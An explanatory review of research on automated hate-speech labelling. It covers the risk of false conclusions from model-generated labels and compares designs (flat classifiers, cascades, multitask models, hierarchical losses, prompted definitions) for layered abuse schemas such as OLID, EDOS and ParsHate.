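The study covers 37 labelling tasks, three of them from Latent Hatred, the dataset of ElSherief and colleagues. For each task, the team wrote hypotheses that compare two sets of texts, for example that a label is more common in tweets containing a certain word. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using five prompts for each hate speech task. The model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if they produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed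 one, or reversed its direction. The risk averages two kinds of failure:

risk = (false positive rate + miss rate + reversal rate) / 2

The false positive rate is the share of wrong results among hypotheses with no difference in the human labels. The other two rates are shares of the hypotheses that have a difference.

| Task | GPT-4o | Average of 18 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit, implicit or no hate | 26% | 38% | 26–56% |
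| six classes of implicit hate | 34% | 42% | 34–57% |
| target group | 39% | 43% | 36–55% |

Random labels had a risk of 53% across all 37 tasks, so some of the small models were no better than chance. The target task had the highest average risk, even though people tend to agree about targets. That may be because it has 26 classes, many of them rare, and the hypotheses also differ from task to task.

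Some of this risk does not come from the models. A result close to the threshold of significance can flip when a handful of labels change, whether people or models assigned them. Across all tasks, using only 1,000 of the human labels led to the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time because the sample was smaller. However, Baumann and colleagues removed every post on which the human annotators had disagreed, which made the labeling easier than it would be in practice. The removal also weakens their finding that risk was unrelated to human agreement, because it left most of the tasks compared with perfect agreement.

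The team also measured the worst case across all 37 tasks. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. With only the seven best models, the figures were 70%, 68% and 20%. These figures show how often a determined researcher could get a false result by picking one bad combination out of dozens.

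For the same model, the best and worst prompts differed by more than ten points of F1 on average, but a prompt's length and whether it included examples explained almost none of the differences in risk. No style of prompt is reliably safe, and a researcher who tries only one cannot know whether another would have changed the result. Risk fell as models became more capable, though the improvement slowed among the larger ones, so models stronger than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, should do better.

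Human labelling was the most dependable protection against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the team added the models' labels without correcting for their errors. However, using only the human labels meant missing more real differences, especially for rare labels. A random sample of 100 hateful tweets from ParsHate would include about seven with implicit hate, far too few to compare one year or one target group with another.

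## Training and prompting models on layered labels

A detector can use a layered schema in several ways, which differ in how much its answer to one question affects the others. OLID is a convenient example because its three levels allow only five outcomes: not offensive, untargeted, individual, group and other.

### One flat classifier

The simplest design ignores the levels and uses a single model to give each of the five outcomes a probability. The most probable outcome becomes the tweet's label. This prevents contradictory labels, such as marking a tweet harmless but also giving it a target. But training penalizes all mistakes equally, so confusing a group with an individual counts as much as missing the abuse altogether. The design also suits only schemas with few outcomes, since every combination of answers needs its own class.

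Rare outcomes are a problem for every design, and the usual remedy is to make mistakes on rare classes count for more. Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, give each class c this weight:

w_c = N / (K × n_c)

Here N is the number of training posts, K is the number of classes and n_c is the number of posts in class c. For OLID's five outcomes, "other" would get a weight of 6.7 and "not offensive" a weight of 0.3, so a mistake on an "other" post would count about 22 times as much as a mistake on a "not offensive" post.

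Weighting helps a model find more hate speech, but the model also mislabels more other tweets as hate speech. *HierSentNet* (Alve, Naznin and colleagues, 2024) tested weighting on the tweet dataset from Davidson and colleagues, using simple models based on short sequences of words and letters. In one model, weighting raised recall on hate speech from 27% to 49% and lowered precision from 55% to 41%. Macro-F1 rose from 0.717 to 0.745, a larger gain than any hierarchy produced on the same tweets.

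### A cascade

A cascade uses a separate model for each level. The first model classifies every tweet as offensive or not, the second classifies those labelled offensive as targeted or untargeted, and the third classifies the targeted ones by type of target. Each model can specialise, and most harmless tweets go through only the first. But the later models can't correct the first model's mistakes. The first model would probably label "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which contains no offensive word, as not offensive, so the second model would never receive it.

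These losses multiply. The best baseline of Zampieri and colleagues, a small neural network, had a recall of 0.63 on offensive tweets, 0.90 on targeted ones and 0.60 on those aimed at a group. If the errors at each level are independent, a cascade of these models would correctly label this share of group-directed tweets:

0.63 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 0.34

That is about 27 of the 78 in the test set. The same calculation gives 0.53 for individuals, 0.40 for untargeted swearing and 0 for "other", so the cascade would label only 38% of the 240 offensive tweets correctly at every level. The true figures could be higher, because a tweet with an obvious insult may be easy to classify at every level. The figure for groups could also be lower, if the first model recognises insults to groups less reliably than ordinary swearing.

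The cascade's first model also wrongly flags 7% of the harmless tweets, about 43 in the test set. The later models were trained only on offensive tweets and have no "harmless" label, so they have to label each of these as targeted or untargeted abuse.

Alve and colleagues show that the order of classification steps in a cascade matters. One of their cascades first separated offensive tweets, the largest class, from the rest, and then separated hate speech from harmless tweets. The second model was trained without offensive tweets, so it labelled any that the first model missed as either hate or harmless. With class weighting, this cascade's macro-F1 was 1.1 to 1.5 points lower than a flat classifier's. A more natural cascade, which first separated abusive from harmless tweets, matched the flat classifier with one kind of model (+0.1 points) and did slightly worse with another (−0.8). On OLID,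 a cascade that followed the dataset's own levels improved only the first decision, by 1.4 points.

A cascade can also multiply probabilities instead of making a firm decision at each step. Suppose the first model gives a post a 55% chance of being abusive, and the second assigns equal probability to hate and mere offensiveness. Each of those labels gets 27.5%, so the cascade labels the post harmless, at 45%. This method can clear a post that the first model narrowly flagged, but it cannot recover abuse that the first model missed, because if the chance of abuse is below 50%, "harmless" is always the most likely label. Alve and colleagues found that multiplying probabilities did not change their results.

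### Scores that assume a perfect filter

Published scores for the finer levels usually leave out errors carried over from earlier levels. In OffensEval 2019, Zampieri and colleagues tested systems at level B only on tweets that annotators had labelled offensive, and at level C only on those with a target. In 2020, Zampieri and colleagues used 850 tweets for the level C test, the same number that annotators had labelled as targeted at level B. Alajmi and Pergola built a cascade for EDOS with a specialist model for each level, but they also scored the finer categories only on posts already known to be sexist.

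Organisers have a good reason to filter test posts by their correct labels, because every team then gets the same posts and errors by a team's first model don't lower the score of its model for targets. But a platform has no correct labels to filter by, so the best scores of 2019 overstate how well the three winning systems would perform in sequence.

Ren and colleagues ran a cascade from start to finish. They trained three BERT models on OLID and tested them on 1,321 tweets held back from the training set. The cascade got all three levels right for 71.7% of the tweets. Two-thirds of OLID's tweets are not offensive, so labeling every tweet "not offensive" would be right about 67% of the time.

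The cascade's first level probably caused most of the errors. Its macro-F1 of about 0.77 on these tweets implies that it misclassified roughly a fifth of them. That would account for around 70% of the cascade's errors. Ren and colleagues attribute only a fifth of the errors to the first level, which is hard to reconcile with that score.

### A shared model with several outputs

In multitask learning, one model reads the post and answers all the questions at once. The questions share an encoder, the part that turns text into numbers, and each has its own small output layer. In the version by Ren and colleagues, training minimises the sum of the losses for the three levels:

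loss = L_A + m_B × L_B + m_C × L_C

The switch m_B is 1 if the tweet is offensive and 0 otherwise, and m_C is 1 only if the tweet also has a target. A tweet that isn't offensive therefore trains only the first output. Learning to find targets may help the encoder recognize abuse, but sharing one encoder may make the model worse at some of the questions. The outputs can also contradict each other, because the model can label a tweet as not offensive and still give it a target.

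Training similar models with and without the extra levels is the fairest way to test whether those levels help with the basic decision. The table shows macro-F1 at level A.

| Study and test set | Trained on level A only | Trained on all three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, OLID | 0.820 | 0.834 |
| Dai and colleagues, SOLID | 0.909 | 0.914 |
| Ren and colleagues, OLID | 0.794 | 0.780 |

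The first result, from *Kungfupanda at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2020), is weaker than it looks. The team used OLID's test set to choose the model's settings, and the 2019 winner, a BERT model for level A alone, had already scored 0.829. The half-point gain on SOLID is more trustworthy because the team submitted its system before those test labels were released. But that gain may come from the multitask version's extra network layers rather than from the layered labels.

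Ren and colleagues found the opposite, although they trained each version only once for this comparison. In five other runs, their level A score varied by only about 0.4 points, so the drop of 1.4 points is probably real. At level B the shared model was 7.1 points worse, but scores there varied by 3.7 points between runs. However, the shared model needed only a third of the parameters and 60% of the time.

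Comparisons between teams suggest that training on the extra levels brings little or no benefit. *Deep Prompt Multi-task Network for Abuse Language Detection* (2024) lists a multitask system with 0.824 at level A, just below the 2019 winner. In OffensEval 2020, a multitask BERT came third at level B with 0.691, well behind an ensemble with 0.746. The teams differed in many other ways, but there is no sign that the extra levels change the score on the basic decision by more than a point or so. This is unsurprising, because two-thirds of OLID's tweets are harmless and the lower levels add no information about them. Predicting ten answers instead of one score in Measuring Hate Speech brought no clear gain either.

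### Do labels for different harms help more?

Independent labels might work better than OLID's levels because annotators apply them to every post. In *It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, 2022), trained students labeled 40,136 tweets about immigration. Four labels cover incivility (profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination) and two cover intolerance (discrimination and hostility). A tweet can have any combination of labels. The models made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label and for each of the two broader categories, and the best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.77.

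Bianchi and colleagues argue that finer labels also improve detection. On the HatEval test set, their models scored between 0.63 and 0.65, while a model trained on HatEval's own data scored 0.52. But their models were trained on different tweets, so the gap may come from the tweets, the definitions or the students' careful discussion of disagreements. AbuseEval had also shown, with its labels merged into one, that HatEval's training data is easy to outperform.

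Their best model classified 71% of the immigration cases correctly in HateCheck, a set of short sentences that test models for particular weaknesses. A BERT model trained on the flat labels of Davidson and colleagues did equally well. About 68% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, so if the share is similar among the immigration cases, labeling them all hateful would score nearly as high.

Bianchi and colleagues compared whole datasets, so their study does not show that the number of labels matters. To show that, they would have had to train the same model on the same tweets twice, once with six labels and once with a single merged label. *Beyond Hate* (2026), which builds on their approach for multimodal content, nevertheless cites the study as evidence that multi-label schemes improve performance.

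### A loss that measures distance in the tree

A hierarchical loss trains a single model and penalizes some errors more than others. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019), a paper on image recognition, describes losses that increase the penalty the further the predicted class is from the correct one in the label hierarchy. The model still assigns each post one class, but when it is wrong, its prediction should be closer to the correct class.

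*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes one way to build such a loss. The model estimates the probability of each correct step from the top of the tree to the correct class, and the loss is a weighted sum of the penalties for those steps:

loss = −(w_1 ln p_1 + w_2 ln p_2 + w_3 ln p_3)

Suppose two models classify a tweet that insults a group. The first gives the correct steps ("offensive", "targeted", "group") probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Both give the correct outcome a probability of 0.36, so an ordinary loss is the same for both. If the steps are weighted 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.39 for the first model and 0.83 for the second, because uncertainty about whether the tweet is offensive now increases the loss more than uncertainty about its target.

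The effect can be modest. In image tests, *Every Untrue Label is Untrue in its Own Way* (2017) used a related loss to raise the share of errors that fell in the correct broad class, but only to 35%. The method also depends on a label tree whose distances reflect how bad each mistake is. EDOS puts descriptive attacks and gender stereotypes in different categories, but its best systems often confused the two, and people reasonably could too. A hierarchical loss would penalize that confusion more than mixing up a casual slur with a backhanded compliment, because those two share a category.

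### Generating the whole frame

A language model can also write out all the answers as text, which lets it produce implied statements as well as labels. GPT-2 did this for Social Bias Frames, with constrained decoding to keep the yes-or-no answers consistent. Modern models are often prompted for a structured record instead. Sachdeva and Boudol gave models a comment, a question about target groups and the ten questions of Measuring Hate Speech, and told them to reply with one record containing only the permitted letters.

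A fixed format ensures that a program can read the reply, but the answers may still contradict each other. A model could output "none of the above" for the target and then "strongly agree" for the statement that the comment dehumanises the group. Each answer may also influence the next, so an early mistake can spread, as in a cascade.

Training a model to explain its labels doesn't guarantee better labels. Nghiem and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to generate a label and an explanation for posts in HateXplain, a dataset labelled hateful, offensive or normal. With 256 examples per class, the model reached a macro-F1 of 0.64, slightly above GPT-5-chat's 0.62. The same model scored 0.72 when trained on all the data without explanations, though explanations may still help when labels are scarce.

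### Putting the schema in the prompt

Researchers can add parts of a schema to a language model's instructions without changing the model. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research, platform rules, official documents and chatbots, and broke them into 14 conceptual elements. The four basic elements are the form of communication, the target, the problematic content and the attribute under attack. The others add detail, such as a list of protected attributes, or new points, such as exceptions or implicit hate speech.

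The team combined these elements into definitions of different lengths and asked three small models whether posts were hate speech. They used 3,901 posts from each of three datasets. The table compares macro-F1 without a definition to macro-F1 with the best of the 16 definitions built from all four basic elements.

| Model | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
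| Llama 3 8B | 0.848 → 0.801 | 0.721 → 0.742 | 0.759 → 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.786 → 0.817 | 0.561 → 0.622 | 0.791 → 0.782 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0.722 → 0.763 | 0.610 → 0.642 | 0.742 → 0.755 |

Flan-T5 improved on all three datasets, Mistral on two and Llama on one. Even these mixed results overstate how much the definitions help, because choosing the best of 16 by their scores on the test posts lets chance inflate the gains. Melis and colleagues suggest that Llama may have seen HateCheck during training, which would explain why it did so well on that dataset without a definition.

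Individual elements had more predictable effects. Telling Mistral that some offensive content is not hate speech lowered its error rate from 35% to 23% on harmless sentences that look hateful, but raised it to 29% on some kinds of real hate speech. An element can therefore change which mistakes a model makes even when it doesn't reduce the total.

### Dividing the work between small models

Zheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) returned to the cascade, using language models, in *Fine-grained Verbal Attack Detection via a Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer Framework*. Their dataset has about 26,000 comments from the Chinese platforms Weibo and Bilibili. Its labels cover whether a comment contains an explicit attack, an implicit one or none, whether the attack has a target, whom it targets, and the attack's type and intent.

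The system divides these questions among four models. The first checks for explicit attacks using only the comment. If it finds none, a second checks for implicit attacks and is also given the comments above it in the thread and earlier replies at the same level. Two more models assign the remaining labels, one for explicit attacks and one for implicit attacks. The table shows how often trained systems got every label right, with sizes in billions of parameters.

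| One model | All labels right | Four models, total size | All labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 14 | 0.45 | 11 | 0.48 |
| none tested | | 24 | 0.52 |

The divided system did worse than a single model at the smallest size and better at larger ones. Its best result came from the largest system in the study, so size explains part of the lead. On the basic question of whether a comment was an attack, both designs had an accuracy of 0.72 at 4 billion parameters. Without training, the divided system got every label right for 13% of the comments, compared with 28% for a single model twice its size.

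Another comparison keeps each model at 1.5 billion parameters. Four such models had the same accuracy and F1 as a single one on all five questions, to two decimal places, although the share of comments with every label right rose from 0.39 to 0.43. Such an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence and needs checking. If the figures are right, dividing the work among four models did not improve accuracy or F1 on any question.

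The labels also limit what we can conclude from these scores. GPT-4 wrote most of the labels, though people labelled the test set. By the published counts, 12,382 comments are labelled as containing no attack, but only 9,074 have "no attack" as the form of the attack. At least 3,300 comments therefore have contradictory labels, and a model trained on them will learn to produce similar contradictions.

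### Results from larger models

The most detailed recent test of larger models is in *From Triage to Impact* (Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues, October 2026). Eight models analysed 1,200 Persian posts in seven steps. They first classified the harm as offensive language, hate speech, dangerous speech or none. They then identified the target, the tactic and the moral values the writer appealed to, quoted the evidence, described the underlying narrative and rated the severity. The table shows macro-F1 for five of the models on the questions with fixed answers, except severity.

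| Question (number of classes) | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm (4) | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.750 |
| Target group (12) | 0.656 | 0.636 | 0.634 | 0.564 | 0.417 |
| Attribute under attack (14) | 0.597 | 0.515 | 0.498 | 0.425 | 0.367 |
| Tactic (6) | 0.754 | 0.756 | 0.655 | 0.531 | 0.431 |
| Moral values (4) | 0.668 | 0.382 | 0.576 | 0.503 | 0.307 |

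Every model did best on the first question, even though the later questions were scored only on posts already known to be harmful. Most of these models named tactics better than targets, although the tactics question comes later, so scores do not simply fall with each step. Rare classes account for some of the drop after the first question. Grok's score for target groups rises to 0.711 if each answer counts equally instead of each class.

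The reference labels came from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was not one of the eight models tested, so the table shows how closely each model agrees with Gemini. Two native speakers labelled a sample of 100 posts. Gemini's labels mostly matched the ones based on their answers for the fixed-answer questions, but less so for the narrative. Grok may lead partly because it labels Persian posts the way Gemini does.

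Kalhor and colleagues also report the clearest benefit from layers. Models predicted severity substantially better when they worked through the first six steps than when they rated it directly, although the gain varied considerably between models. This is plausible because severity depends on the target and on whether the post incites violence. But Gemini had followed the same steps to produce the reference ratings, so following them may bring a model's ratings closer to Gemini's without bringing them closer to a person's. The result also covers only one of the extra questions, and does not show that the steps help a model decide whether a post is harmful.

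### Using layers to find failures

There is only weak evidence that layered labels help models, small or large, decide more accurately whether a text is abusive. The labels are more useful for finding out what a detector gets wrong.

In ParsHate, the two best models that Bokaei and colleagues trained, versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, had an average F1 of 0.84 on explicit hate, but only 0.03 and 0.06 on implicit hate. These poor results would barely lower an overall score, because only 7% of the hateful tweets are implicit. Llama labelled the tweet harmless in 83% of its errors on implicit hate, and labelled it hateful but chose the wrong target in 12%. Detecting implicit hate is therefore a higher priority for improving the model than identifying the target.

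Bokaei and colleagues report that GPT-5 found more of the implicit hate than Llama did, though it also flagged harmless metaphors. Implicit hate made up 22% of the hateful tweets that GPT-5 missed, compared with 31% for Llama. The lower share alone would not show that GPT-5 found more implicit hate, because the share also falls when a model misses more explicit hate.

In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) used layered labels to check whether models follow their datasets' definitions. They broke the definitions of six datasets into parts, such as which groups count as targets and whether incitement to violence is included. They added matching labels to HateCheck's sentences and tested models trained on each dataset. Davidson and colleagues' definition covers incitement to violence, incitement to hatred and insults to groups, but models trained on their tweets did well only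 on incitement to violence. Models trained on Measuring Hate Speech missed many attacks on the groups its definition names.

Some of these failures may come from the test, since HateCheck's short, artificial sentences differ from the posts the models learned from. The method is still practical because a team with a large flat dataset can find out which kinds of abuse its detector misses by adding the extra labels only to the test sentences.
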